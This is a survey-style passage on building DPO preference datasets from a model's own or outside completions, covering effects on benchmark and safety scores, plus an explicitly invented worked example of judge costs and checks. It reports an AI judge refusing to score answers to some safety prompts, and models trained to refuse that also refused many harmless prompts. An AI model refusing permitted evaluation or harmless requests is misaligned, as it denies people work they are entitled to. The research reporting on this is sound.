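The quality of a model's own answers is limited by the model's ability. In *InCo-DPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether the higher quality of a far stronger model's answers would make up for their being unlike the trained model's own. For each UltraFeedback prompt, they drew five answers from the trained model and five from Qwen2.5 72B, then used the reward model ArmoRM to pick the best and worst of each five.

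Qwen's pairs gave Mistral 7B, taken straight after the supervised fine-tuning stage of Zephyr's recipe, a clearly higher length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 than its own pairs did. But for Llama 3 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 9B, which had already been through much more training, Qwen's pairs did worse than the models' own.

Llama 3 scored slightly lower with outside pairs (46.9%) than with its own (48.1%), and the two were level on a second benchmark, Arena-Hard. Gemma 2 scored 68.4% with its own pairs, 65.8% with Qwen's, 65.9% with Llama 3.3 70B's and 57.2% with Athene 70B's. The choice of outside model can therefore affect the score more than the choice between outside and own completions.

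Wang and colleagues measured how natural a completion is for the trained model with this weight:

$$w(x,y)=\exp\left(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t}\log\frac{\pi(y_t)}{\sum_{v}\pi(v)^2}\right)$$

The numerator is the probability that the model gives to the token in the text. The denominator is the average probability of a token that the model samples at that point, so the model's own text scores close to 1. Gemma's completions scored 0.91 and Qwen's 0.54.

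Wang and colleagues used this measure to design a compromise in which Qwen writes the first two to eight tokens of an answer and the trained model writes the rest at a temperature of 0.6. For Gemma, the weight stayed at 0.90, while the average reward rose most of the way to Qwen's level. The win rate reached 71.9% for Gemma and 50.6% for Llama 3, higher than with either source alone. Some of that lead may come from tuning, since they searched for the best training settings for their own method but used recommended settings for the on-policy pairs.

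One of their examples also shows why a higher reward isn't always an improvement. A prompt asks for an event where "you" made a positive difference to someone's life. Gemma replied that, as a language model, it had no such experiences. When its answer had to begin with Qwen's words "A few years ago", it invented a story about tutoring a girl in mathematics. ArmoRM scored the first answer 0.08 and the invented story 0.23.

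### Does the answer depend on how good the model already is?

The Mistral result suggests that a weak model benefits from outside completions, while a competent one benefits from its own. Sun and colleagues similarly propose that a model first needs varied data to learn what people prefer, and later needs high-quality data close to its own output.

Their best evidence comes from training the same model twice in a row with every combination of sources. The outside pairs were UltraFeedback's, with new labels from PairRM. These are the final win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

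| First round | Second round | Zephyr's starting model | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside | Outside | 23.8 | 27.8 |
| Outside | Own | 33.3 | 40.6 |
| Own | Outside | 22.2 | 36.4 |
| Own | Own | 19.2 | 44.5 |

Zephyr's starting model did much better when trained on outside pairs first and its own pairs second than with any other order. Llama 3, a finished chat model, did best with its own pairs in both rounds. The comparison holds the model fixed and changes only the order, so it supports the idea of stages better than a comparison between different models could.

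Zephyr's starting model wrote short answers. The first round of training on pairs from other models more than doubled their average length, while training on the model's own pairs increased it by about half. The benchmark corrects for length but not for the extra content a longer answer can hold. The pairs from other models probably showed the model a kind of answer it rarely produced by itself.

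The rule can be tested further by putting together results from different studies. This table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in order of the model's score before DPO:

| Trained model | Before | Outside pairs | Own pairs | Study and reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.0 | Sun and colleagues, PairRM |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 5.4 | 7.2 | 4.9 | Sun and colleagues, PairRM |
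| Phi-2 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 | Sun and colleagues, PairRM |
| Zephyr's starting model | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 | Sun and colleagues, PairRM |
| Tülu 3 8B before DPO | 8.5 | 14.2 | 15.2 | *SIMPLEMIX*, Skywork |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 22.6 | 46.9 | 48.1 | Wang and colleagues, ArmoRM |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 24.4 | 27.9 | 27.3 | *SIMPLEMIX*, Skywork |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 | Sun and colleagues, PairRM |
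| Gemma 2 9B | 47.9 | 65.8 | 68.4 | Wang and colleagues, ArmoRM |

The four weakest models all did better with outside pairs, and four of the other five did better with their own. The starting score therefore predicts fairly well which kind of pairs works better, but it doesn't explain the size of the difference. Zephyr's starting model and the Tülu 3 model had almost the same starting score, yet outside pairs did 7.1 points better than the model's own pairs for Zephyr and 0.9 points worse for Tülu 3. The same kind of pairs did better in both Llama 3 experiments, but the margin was 6.3 points in one and 1.2 in the other.

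Other results fit less well. Outside pairs harmed only the weaker Baichuan model, although the style shortcut could explain that. Of the two very small models Wang and colleagues also trained, Gemma 2 2B did equally well with either source, and SmolLM2 135M did slightly better with its own, though its win rate was about 1% either way. The evidence for outside data also covers fewer models than it seems to, because the largest difference in the table and Wang and colleagues' Mistral result both come from Mistral 7B at the same stage of Zephyr's recipe.

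It may make more sense to define a "weak" model relative to the outside completions than by a fixed level. Sun and colleagues built a test on this idea. For each prompt, a judge compares each of two completions from the model being trained with each of two outside completions, making four comparisons. If the outside completions win more than half of the comparisons overall, the developer should train on them, and otherwise on the model's own.

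Llama 3's completions won 62% of comparisons with UltraFeedback's, while those from Zephyr's starting model won 40% and Phi-2's won 23%. Across five models, each before training and after one round on either source, the test picked the better source in 14 of 15 cases, though in some of them the better source led by less than a point. The exception was Zephyr's starting model after a round on its own pairs, which won 58% of comparisons but still gained more from outside pairs.

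The test would probably have favored the wrong pairs in *InCo-DPO*. Qwen's answers had a higher average reward than those of Llama 3 or Gemma 2, so they would probably have won most comparisons, but both models did better when trained on their own pairs. Higher quality seems to be enough when the model being trained has had little training, while for a finished chat model the unfamiliarity of the text matters too. The test is still worth running because it needs only a few hundred prompts and no training, but a developer with a finished chat model should want more than a narrow win before choosing outside data.

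### Mixing the two sources

Mixing avoids having to pick one source. *SIMPLEMIX* kept the number of pairs the same and took half the data from each source. These are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Trained model and prompts | Before | Outside | Own | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B before DPO, UltraFeedback | 8.5 | 14.2 | 15.2 | 20.6 |
| Tülu 3 8B before DPO, HelpSteer2 | 8.5 | 14.7 | 15.3 | 21.1 |
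| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, UltraFeedback | 24.4 | 27.9 | 27.3 | 29.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, HelpSteer2 | 24.4 | 24.8 | 25.1 | 29.1 |

The mix did best in all four tests, and each time it had the best average on eight other benchmarks. An even split did better on UltraFeedback than any other proportion tested.

The quality of the outside half matters. *SIMPLEMIX* improved results further by keeping only the 40% of UltraFeedback pairs with the highest total reward and mixing them with an equal amount of on-policy data. In most of its tests on outside pairs alone, selecting pairs by reward also worked better than selecting those with the highest probability under the model being trained, which suggests that familiarity isn't all that matters.

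*What Matters in Data for DPO?* supports the emphasis on quality. The researchers used a Skywork reward model to sort five completions per prompt into tiers, then trained the Tülu 3 8B model on different combinations. Improving the chosen completion from the low tier to the best raised the win rate from 25.8% to 36.5% when the rejected one was always the worst. When the chosen completion was always the best, changing the rejected one from the high tier to the worst raised the win rate only from 33.6% to 36.5%.

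They then added rejected completions from the trained model:

| Outside data | No on-policy data | 10% on-policy | 20% on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-quality chosen completions | 34.5 | 39.4 | 39.2 |
| Low-quality chosen completions | 25.8 | 27.7 | 27.4 |

A small amount of on-policy data helped, especially when the chosen completions were good, but doubling the amount gave no further improvement. With the better outside data, the TruthfulQA score fell by about two points when on-policy data was added.

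Comparing this study with *SIMPLEMIX* suggests that the quality of outside completions can matter more than the choice between outside and own pairs. Both studies trained the same model and used the same reward model, but outside pairs alone raised the trained model's win rate by 5.7 points in one and 21.8 in the other. Training and evaluation settings differed, but much of the gap probably comes from better outside completions. In *SIMPLEMIX*, results for this model differed by only about a point between outside and own pairs.

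A mix can also go wrong if the outside completion is always chosen and the trained model's is always rejected. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* shows that, for small β, this is almost the same as ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen completions. The rejected completions are random samples from the model, so training pushes down every answer in proportion to how common it is. Because the probabilities must still add up to 100%, these pushes cancel on average, leaving only the pull towards the chosen completions.

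The experiment supports this. On UltraFeedback prompts, DPO with fresh rejected completions from the model being trained gave a win rate of 37.6%, and fine-tuning on the chosen completions alone gave 35.8%. The two methods scored within a point of each other on four other benchmarks. Imitating the chosen completions helps while they are better than the model's own, but it can do harm later, as it did during Olmo 3 Think's development.

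Wang and colleagues tried the same arrangement, dropping any pair in which the trained model's answer had the higher reward, and got worse results than with the model's own pairs alone. Yan and colleagues found that pairing official solutions with the model's own errors barely changed the scores. It is safer to let the judge decide, as Tülu 3 did, so that the trained model's completion is sometimes the chosen one.

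### Does a reward model need a different mix?

A reward model doesn't write text, so it can learn from completions that it would never have produced, and the probability argument doesn't apply to it directly. Its scores also don't have to add up to a fixed total, so lowering one doesn't shift probability to an unknown third answer.

Yan and colleagues trained a 33B reward model and a DPO model on the same data and found that the reward model's accuracy rose more steadily, while the DPO model overfitted more. They link this to the reward model's loss, which is equally sensitive to the chosen and the rejected score. But DPO's loss is also equally sensitive to its two implicit rewards, so the difference must come from what the scores represent.

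The source of the completions still matters for a reward model, which has to score the trained model's own text during reinforcement learning. This is a reason to include completions from the trained model and update them, as Llama 2's developers did. It is also useful to include some completions from other models, because the trained model's style may change during training. A reward model meant for several trained models needs this wider range even more, because completions from one of them are off-policy for the others.

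None of these studies trained reward models on different mixes and compared the results. Tülu 3 comes closest, because Lambert and colleagues reused one of their DPO mixes to train a reward model. They did not try to tune the reward model, and reinforcement learning with it gave a slightly lower average than DPO and took about 14 times as much machine time. A mix made for DPO can therefore produce a usable reward model, but it is not known whether another mix would produce a better one.

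## Effects on safety training

DPO can also train a model to refuse harmful requests, using pairs in which a safe completion is chosen over a harmful one. *More is Less*, by Wang and colleagues, most directly tests how the source of the completions affects this training. Models trained on its different datasets had almost the same average scores on general benchmarks but very different results on safety.

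### Seven ways to build safety pairs

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, on a mix of UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety preference dataset. They then trained each model using DPO with 10,000 PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, building the preference pairs in seven ways.

To test the results, they gave each model the first 100 prompts of AdvBench, a collection of plainly worded harmful requests. GPT-4o scored every answer from 1 (least harmful) to 5 (most harmful). The *attack success rate* is the share of answers that scored 5:

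| How they built the pairs | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B v0.1 | Mistral 7B v0.3 | Qwen2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's answer chosen, own rejected | 53% | 56% | 30% | 52% | 66% | 66% |
| Larger open model's answer chosen, own rejected | 47% | 50% | 33% | 62% | 69% | 68% |
| Dataset's chosen answer kept, own rejected | 51% | 64% | 31% | 56% | 69% | 68% |
| Best and worst from a pool of six small models | 39% | 26% | 3% | 17% | 45% | 40% |
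| Best and worst from a pool of 11 models | 25% | 30% | 4% | 5% | 30% | 39% |
| Dataset's original pairs, with human labels | 22% | 27% | 4% | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Best and worst of the model's own answers | 10% | 16% | 1% | 3% | 27% | 29% |

In the first three rows, an answer's source determined its label. A reward model chose the best and worst answers for both pools and for the model's own pairs. GPT-4o wrote some of the completions and graded the results, but it didn't label any pairs.

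The general benchmark scores came from separate training runs on UltraFeedback prompts. For each model, the average over five benchmarks varied by no more than two points between methods, but some individual scores varied more. With GPT-4o's answers as the chosen responses, Mistral 7B v0.3 scored 37% on the knowledge test MMLU, compared with 43% with its own pairs, but it scored 11 points higher on TruthfulQA.

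Neither set of tests measures *over-refusal*, which means refusing harmless requests. A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero, so a low rate alone doesn't show that a model is a good assistant.

### The style explanation and its problems

Wang and colleagues blame style shortcuts. The training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps when GPT-4o's answer was always the chosen one, but it fell slowly when both answers came from the model being trained. A linear classifier, which adds up weighted features of a text, also separated GPT-4o's answers from the model's own with almost no overlap.

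They then plotted the classifier's loss against the attack success rate for all the models and datasets. Safety was best when the chosen and rejected answers were moderately easy to separate. In their view, a model can learn very separable pairs from style alone, while pairs that are hard to separate may differ too little in safety or have contradictory labels.

The plot can't show that separability is the cause, because the datasets also differ in who wrote the answers and how they were labeled. The best results came from the models' own pairs, so the "moderate" level may just be where those pairs fall.

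Training loss can also fall without any change in behaviour when one model writes both completions. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes DPO on a 1.7B Brazilian Portuguese model, using pairs the model had generated itself. In every pair, a refusal was preferred to a harmful answer. The model learned to rank nearly all its training pairs correctly but refused none of 16 new harmful requests. Two attempts with pairs from other sources also failed. Supervised fine-tuning on refusals worked much better, and the next version of the model refused 97.2% of 218 harmful requests.

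Wang and colleagues tried removing three possible clues from the pairs that combined the dataset's chosen answers with the model's own:

| Change to the pairs | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| Similar average length for chosen and rejected answers | 49% |
| Stray markers and list symbols removed | 60% |
| Only pairs with equal relevance scores from GPT-4 | 53% |

With 100 prompts, the standard error of the difference between two such rates is about seven points, so none of these changes had a clear effect. Probably none of the three clues explains the problem alone. A combination still could, and these tests didn't cover the pairs with GPT-4o's answers, which were the ones the classifier separated easily.

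### How large are the differences?

The same kind of calculation shows which differences between the seven methods are reliable. For two attack success rates *p₁* and *p₂*, each from *n* prompts, the standard error of the difference is:

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

For Llama 3.1 8B, whose own pairs gave 16%, the results are:

| Alternative | Its attack success rate | Difference from own pairs | 95% interval |
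|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's answer always chosen | 56% | 40 points | 28 to 52 |
| Pool of six | 26% | 10 points | −1 to 21 |
| Pool of 11 | 30% | 14 points | 2 to 26 |

These intervals treat the two sets of answers as independent. Every model answered the same prompts, so a prompt-by-prompt comparison could be more precise. The intervals also leave out the variation between training runs.

For all six models, always choosing GPT-4o's answer did 29 to 49 points worse than using the model's own pairs. The better of the two pools was only 2 to 15 points behind the model's own pairs, and at most three points behind for both Mistral models and Qwen2. Still, the model's own pairs beat the pool of 11 every time. If there were no real difference, this would happen by chance once in 64 times, but some of the six models are closely related, so they are not independent tests. A repeat with prompts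 from another dataset, HH-RLHF, also favoured the models' own pairs.

The order changes with a different measure of safety. Wang and colleagues also used a keyword check, which counts an attack as successful if the answer contains no standard refusal phrase. Averaged over the six models, the results are:

| Measure | GPT-4o's answer always chosen | Pool of 11 | Own pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, graded by GPT-4o | 54% | 22% | 14% |
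| Average harm score from GPT-4o, from 1 to 5 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Attack success rate, keyword check | 77% | 36% | 54% |

The pool of 11 tied with Llama 3.1's own pairs on the keyword check and beat the other five models' own pairs.

GPT-4o's scores are probably more trustworthy than the keyword check. In one case, the keyword check counted 89 of a model's 100 answers as successful attacks, but GPT-4o gave that model's answers an average harm score of 1.15, so nearly all of them must have been harmless. Menezes and colleagues read the six answers that their own automatic check had failed to recognise as refusals, and found that four were refusals in unexpected wording.

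But a judge's grades also depend on its prompt. Menezes and colleagues cite a test by Zhang in which changing the judge's prompt moved the measured rate of harmful answers by up to 24.2 points. For all six models, that is more than the gap between the model's own pairs and the better pool.

There is strong evidence that always choosing another source's answer over the model's own works badly for safety. This method did much worse than the pool of 11 on both measures for every model, even though that pool also included GPT-4o's answers. The evidence that one model's answers are safer to train on than a judged pool is much weaker.

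### Rejecting a model's own refusals

Two rows of the first table have the same chosen answers. The original pairs use other answers from the dataset as the rejected answers, while the third method uses the trained model's own. This change alone raised the attack success rate by 27 to 37 points.

The original pairs were fully off-policy, so unfamiliar text can't be the main problem. The models had already been through some safety training, so some of their own answers were probably refusals. A rule that always rejects the model's own answer trains the model against those refusals.

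Harmful chosen answers may have weakened safety training. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to check PKU-SafeRLHF, and it classified 82.2% of the chosen answers as unsafe. In that dataset, "chosen" only means the safer of two answers, and both can be harmful. If the chosen answer is harmful and the rejected one is a refusal, the pair teaches the model to comply with harmful requests.

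This explanation fits the dataset's answers better than it fits GPT-4o's, which were presumably safer. A good test would keep the GPT-4o answers and the model's own, but have the reward model label them. Wang and colleagues describe this design, but their full table of safety results doesn't include it.

Some later recipes correct the labels and keep the completions. *BSO* (2026) describes SafeDPO, which swaps the labels when the chosen answer is unsafe and the rejected one is safe. Kumar and colleagues kept only pairs in which GPT-4o-mini judged the chosen answer safe and the rejected one unsafe. They also started training with easier pairs and updated DPO's reference model during training. Compared with standard DPO, this lowered the rate of harmful answers on unfamiliar prompts by 13.6 points, with almost no over-refusal. GPT-4o-mini graded those answers too, so any mistakes it made in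 filtering could also affect the results.

Changing only the training method can have as large an effect as changing the completions. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) cuts both completions in a pair to the length of the shorter one. With the same PKU-SafeRLHF data, this raised the share of safe answers on AdvBench from 45.2% to 82.1% for Mistral 7B and from 78.3% to 87.3% for Llama 3 8B. The paper's suggested explanation is that a refusal and a harmful answer usually differ within the first few words.

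### Safety scores in Tülu 3 and Olmo 3

*More is Less* didn't test a pool labelled by GPT-4. Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 used such pools, and their developers published safety scores from before and after DPO. Higher scores are better:

| Model | Preference data | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | Judged by GPT-4o | 93.1 | 87.2 |
| Tülu 3 70B | Judged by GPT-4o | 94.4 | 89.0 |
| Tülu 3 405B | Judged by GPT-4o | 87.7 | 85.5 |
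| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | Judged by GPT-4.1, plus a fixed pair | 89.5 | 89.9 |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B | Judged by GPT-4.1, plus a fixed pair | 92.1 | 88.9 |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | Fixed pair | 65.8 | 67.7 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | Fixed pair | 64.8 | 65.3 |

Safety fell in four of the five models trained on judged pairs. Mixing completions from several models may not be the cause. Tülu 3's judge used UltraFeedback's criteria, which leave out safety, so it could prefer a detailed answer to a harmful request over a refusal. Neither Lambert and colleagues nor Ettinger and colleagues report a matching run with only the model's own completions, so the table can't show whether such a run would have been safer.

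Safety didn't fall in the Think models, unlike in *More is Less*, even though the chosen answers in their fixed pair always came from an outside model. The rejected answers also came from an outside model, so this training never rejected the Olmo models' own refusals. That supports the idea that the harm comes from rejecting the model's own answers, although the starting models and safety tests differed. A fixed pair can still pass on other problems. Blank and colleagues traced a tendency to give in to users' objections mainly to Olmo 3's fixed pair, and that tendency persisted through reinforcement learning.

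The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* describes a more recent recipe that uses the model's own completions and gives the judge, gpt-oss-120b, separate instructions for safety prompts. The judge scores the safety of each final answer from 1 to 5. This recipe avoids both of the likely problems, but the report doesn't compare it with a pool of several models.

A judge may also refuse to score harmful material. When Menezes and colleagues used Claude to grade a benchmark, it refused to score any answer to two of the six safety prompts. The average then covered only four prompts, and eight earlier reports had the same unnoticed problem. In a preference dataset, this could remove the most sensitive prompts, so a developer should count the judge's refusals.

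### Safety examples in the model's own words

Other evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning on safe answers, which uses no rejected ones. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, told reasoning models that a prompt was harmful and that they should refuse it. They kept the answers that a safety classifier accepted, added the models' ordinary answers to harmless prompts, and trained each model on its own text. These are the results for Qwen3 1.7B:

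| Training data | Harmful answers, average of three tests | Harmless prompts refused | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6% | 1.2% | 64.9 |
| SafeChain, written by a larger model | 49.6% | 1.6% | 60.9 |
| STAR-1, written by a larger model | 30.6% | 10.8% | 65.0 |
| ThinkSafe, written by the model itself | 22.5% | 2.0% | 64.4 |

SafeChain and ThinkSafe use the same prompts, so the comparison between them is fairly well controlled. It still doesn't isolate the effect of the answers' source, because the instruction to refuse may account for some of ThinkSafe's advantage.

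Training a model on another model's safety answers can make it safer but too cautious. *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) reports that this training greatly reduced successful attacks on a model that reasons about images, but increased over-refusal. In a matched comparison in *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026), over-refusal fell from 15.2% to 5.2% when checked answers from the model being trained replaced the outside answers.

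Training a model on its own answers doesn't by itself prevent over-refusal. In another experiment, López-Ávila and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B to refuse requests for political persuasion, using refusals it had written itself. Unsafe answers on broader tests fell from 26.3% to 0.1%, but the model also refused 74% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, up from 2%. Adding pairs of similar harmful and harmless prompts reduced refusals of the harmless prompts in new pairs from 32.9% to 4.2%, while refusals of the harmful ones fell only from 91.9% to 87.7%.

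## Planning and checking a dataset, with a worked example

Suppose a small team has an 8B chat model that has finished supervised fine-tuning, and 20,000 prompts: 12,000 for general chat, 5,000 for mathematics and 3,000 for coding. The team wants one preference pair per prompt for DPO. (The team and the results of its checks are invented.) It is considering three designs:

- *Pool:* four outside models, drawn at random from a pool of ten, each answer the prompt once.
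- *Own samples:* the trained model answers eight times with the same settings.
- *Mix:* three outside models from the pool and the trained model answer once each.

In every design, a judge scores all the completions to a prompt, and the team keeps the best and the worst.

### What the labels cost

The judge is GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI released in November 2026. It costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens (Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*).

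Like UltraFeedback, the team sends four requests per prompt, one for each aspect, so every design needs 80,000 requests. Cui and colleagues report average lengths of 185 tokens for a prompt and 305 for a completion. The team guesses that the instructions and scoring standard take 500 tokens, and that the judge produces 75 tokens of score and rationale and 100 tokens of reasoning for each completion. OpenAI bills reasoning as output, and according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Sol*, developers can't switch reasoning off for this model.

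With *k* completions in a request, the cost in dollars is:

$$\frac{2\,(685+305k)+10\,(175k)}{1{,}000{,}000}=\frac{1370+2360k}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

| | Pool | Own samples | Mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completions to generate | 80,000 | 160,000 | 80,000 |
| Judge requests | 80,000 | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| Input tokens | 152 million | 250 million | 152 million |
| Output tokens | 56 million | 112 million | 56 million |
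| Judge, standard price | $865 | $1,620 | $865 |
| Judge, batch price | $432 | $810 | $432 |
| Generation, at an assumed $1 per million tokens | $24 | $49 | $24 |
| Expected quality gap, in points | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

The batch price is for requests that can wait, and is half the standard price according to TrustList. The quality gaps use the invented spreads from the section on sampling settings. The figure for the mix assumes that the trained model is about as good as a typical model in the pool.

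The eight-sample design costs nearly twice as much to judge and still gives a smaller gap. Using 24 samples per prompt would match the pool's gap but raise the cost of judging to about $4,600.

Tülu 3's labeling cost provides a check on the token guesses. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* puts the cost of Tülu 3's GPT-4o labels at about $10,000 for 271,000 prompts, or 3.7 cents per prompt. OpenAI's *Pricing* page lists GPT-4o at $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. At those prices, four requests per prompt would cost about $8,400 using the same guesses without reasoning tokens, which is reasonably close. At GPT-4's list price of $30 for input and $60 for output, UltraFeedback's aspect scores would cost about $19,000, excluding the separate written feedback.

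The number of reasoning tokens is the least certain part of the estimate. OpenAI notes in its business rate card that a higher reasoning effort doesn't change the price per token but can change how many tokens a model uses. At 2,000 reasoning tokens per request instead of 400, the pool's bill would rise from $865 to about $2,100. Longer completions, at 1,000 tokens each, would raise it to only about $1,300. A trial of 100 prompts will show the real token counts for a few dollars.

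The team could spend less by asking for one overall rating instead of four aspect scores, as a replication of Cui and colleagues' pipeline in Argilla's software library distilabel does. This would cut the cost of labeling the pool to about $216, but the judge would no longer consider each aspect separately. Alternatively, the team could keep the aspect scores and use a cheaper judge. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 and $0.50, a twentieth of Sol's price, so labeling the pool would cost about $43. Before switching, the team should compare Luna's labels with Sol's on a trial batch.

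The order of the text within a request also affects the bill. If the prompt and completions come first and the standard for the aspect comes last, the four requests for a prompt begin with the same text. TrustList lists $2.50 per million tokens to store that shared text and $0.10 per million to reuse it. If the requests arrive close enough together, reusing the text would save about $146 of the $865.

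The team should finish any relabelling before the provider withdraws the judge model. OpenAI announced GPT-4o's shutdown only three months in advance, and a dataset labelled partly by one judge and partly by its successor has two scoring standards.

### Checking the judge's verdicts

The team chooses the mix, which has done well in published tests and costs no more than the pool. Before paying for all 20,000 prompts, it runs 1,000 of them, keeping the same proportions of chat, mathematics and coding. The pool contains no models from OpenAI or Anthropic because the team wants judges from both companies.

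*Wins per generator* come first because counting them takes almost no work. With four completions per prompt, a model of average quality should be chosen about 25% of the time and rejected about 25% of the time.

| Generator | Completions | Chosen | Rejected | Chosen, when in the final pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest outside model | 300 | 48% | 8% | 86% |
| Typical outside model | 300 | 25% | 23% | 52% |
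| Weakest outside model | 300 | 4% | 61% | 6% |
| Trained model | 1,000 | 22% | 24% | 48% |

The problem is the weakest model, which appears in 195 of the 1,000 pairs and loses 94% of them. A model trained on these pairs could easily learn to reject its style instead of judging quality. The team replaces it with a somewhat stronger model, preferably a smaller one from the same family as a model already in the pool.

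In the last row, the trained model's completions win about as often as they lose, so training won't simply push down the model's own answers. But these completions appear in only 46% of the pairs, and the other 54% are fully off-policy. Including one on-policy completion per prompt doesn't put one in every pair, because the judge may rank it in the middle.

Measuring *agreement with a second judge* costs more. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 and $40 per million tokens according to Willison, so scoring the 1,000 prompts would cost about $173 if it used as many tokens as Sol. Excluding ties, Fable agrees with Sol on 82% of all pairs but only 68% of the 150 coding pairs.

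If both judges are right with probability *a* and make independent mistakes, they agree with probability *a*² + (1 − *a*)². Agreement of 82% then means that each judge is right 90% of the time, and agreement of 68% means that each is right 80% of the time. Both accuracy estimates are too high if the judges share mistakes, but the drop on coding is still useful to know about. Running the code would check the coding labels better than a third judge would, so the team adds automatic tests for the coding prompts and relabels those pairs by the results.

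*Agreement after swapping the order* needs a control because a judge that reasons can give different scores to identical requests, and developers can't always make it repeatable. According to OpenAI's changelog, GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept a custom temperature. It also returns no log probabilities, which could have shown how close a verdict was. The team therefore scores the 1,000 prompts twice more with Sol, once in the original order and once reversed, for $43 each time. The verdict stays the same for 91% of pairs in the repeat and 86% after the reversal, so order accounts for only about five of the 14 percentage points of changed verdicts.

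Shuffling the completions for every prompt spreads that effect evenly across the generators. The remaining changes are noise, mostly in pairs with close scores. Scoring the whole dataset again would double the bill, but rescoring only the closest 12% would cost about $104.

### Checking the pairs

*The longer completion wins* in 64% of the pairs. To tell bias from real quality, the team looks at pairs whose scores differ by 0.25 points or less, where the completions should be about equally good. The longer completion wins 71% of those and 63% of the rest, which suggests that the judge uses length to settle close cases. Dropping the close pairs removes those where the preference for length is strongest, but lowers the overall figure by only a point. If the figure were 80%, the team would also limit the difference in length between the two completions, at least for chat prompts.

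*A style-only classifier* tests whether style features together predict which completion was chosen. The team puts the two completions in each pair in random order and takes the differences in length, bold text, headings, list items and exclamation marks. It then trains a logistic regression on these differences to predict the chosen completion. It trains on four fifths of the prompts, tests on the remaining fifth, and rotates until every pair has been in the test set. Accuracy is 70%, with a standard error of about 1.4 points, compared with 64% for length alone.

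Most of the extra accuracy comes from bold text. In 30% of pairs only the chosen completion has it, and in 14% only the rejected one does. Discarding pairs at random from the first group until the two groups are equal removes 16% of the dataset (3,200 of 20,000 pairs) and lowers the classifier's accuracy to 65%. Removing bold text from every completion would keep those pairs, but the model would see no bold text in this stage of training. No classifier accuracy is known to be safe, so it makes sense to remove the clues that can be removed with little loss and leave the others.

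The team drops *near-ties*, the pairs within 0.25 points, which make up 12% of the trial batch. If near-ties are equally common after the bold-text filter, 14,784 of the original 20,000 pairs remain. At that rate, a team that needs 20,000 finished pairs would need about 27,000 prompts. If near-ties cluster in one type of prompt, such as simple factual questions, harder prompts will help more than extra completions.

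*Reading pairs by hand* comes last because the earlier checks show where to look. The team reads 100 pairs with the labels hidden: 50 at random, 30 on which the two judges disagreed, and the 20 with the highest chosen scores, where Argilla found UltraFeedback's faulty ratings. In the random 50, the readers prefer the chosen completion 39 times, call it a tie six times and prefer the rejected one five times. That last rate is 10%, with a 95% interval from 4% to 21%, so 50 pairs are too few to measure the error rate well.

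Reading 50 pairs is a good way to find faults that nobody thought to count. A fault in 5% of pairs has a 92% chance of appearing at least once in 50. In this example, the readers notice several completions that stop in the middle of a sentence. The team had copied the 512-token limit on completions from Argilla's replication. It raises the limit, generates the completions again and repeats the trial, since longer answers will also change the length results. The team should also check the replication's limit of 2,048 tokens for the judge, because reasoning could use up those tokens before the judge has written any scores.

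After the full run, the team repeats the counts and the style classifier on all 20,000 pairs.

### A pilot that separates the two questions

The checks can find a bad dataset, but they can't show whether another source of completions would have trained a better model. Simply comparing the pool with the trained model's own samples would mix up the number of generators with their identity. A pilot with four arms can separate the two:

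| Arm | Who writes the two completions in a pair | On-policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Own | The trained model writes both | Fully |
| Single outside | One outside model writes both | No |
| Two outside | Two different outside models write one each | No |
| Own and outside | The trained model writes one, an outside model the other | Half |

Comparing "single outside" with "two outside" tests the effect of the number of generators. Comparing "own" with "single outside" tests the effect of on-policy completions when there is one generator, and comparing "own and outside" with "two outside" tests it when there are two. The effect will probably be smaller in the last comparison, because only one completion in each pair is on-policy.

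The pilot uses three outside models with benchmark scores close to the trained model's. Each of the four models answers 8,000 prompts four times, and Sol scores all 16 completions to a prompt together, so the same standard applies to every arm. This costs about $1,250, or $626 at the batch price. Sixteen completions is a lot for one request, so the team should repeat the order check before trusting the scores.

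For each prompt, the team then picks the pair in each arm whose quality gap is closest to 0.75 points, a target low enough for four samples from one model to reach. It drops the prompt if any arm misses the target by more than 0.25. If 5,000 prompts remain, each arm trains on 5,000 pairs with the same prompts, judge and average gap. The average score of the chosen completions should also match across arms. In the own-and-outside arm, the trained model's completion should be the chosen one in half of the pairs.

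Each arm needs at least three training runs. In the arm with one outside model per run, each run uses a different model, so that the result doesn't depend on one unusual model. The arm with two outside models per run draws on the same three models over its three runs.

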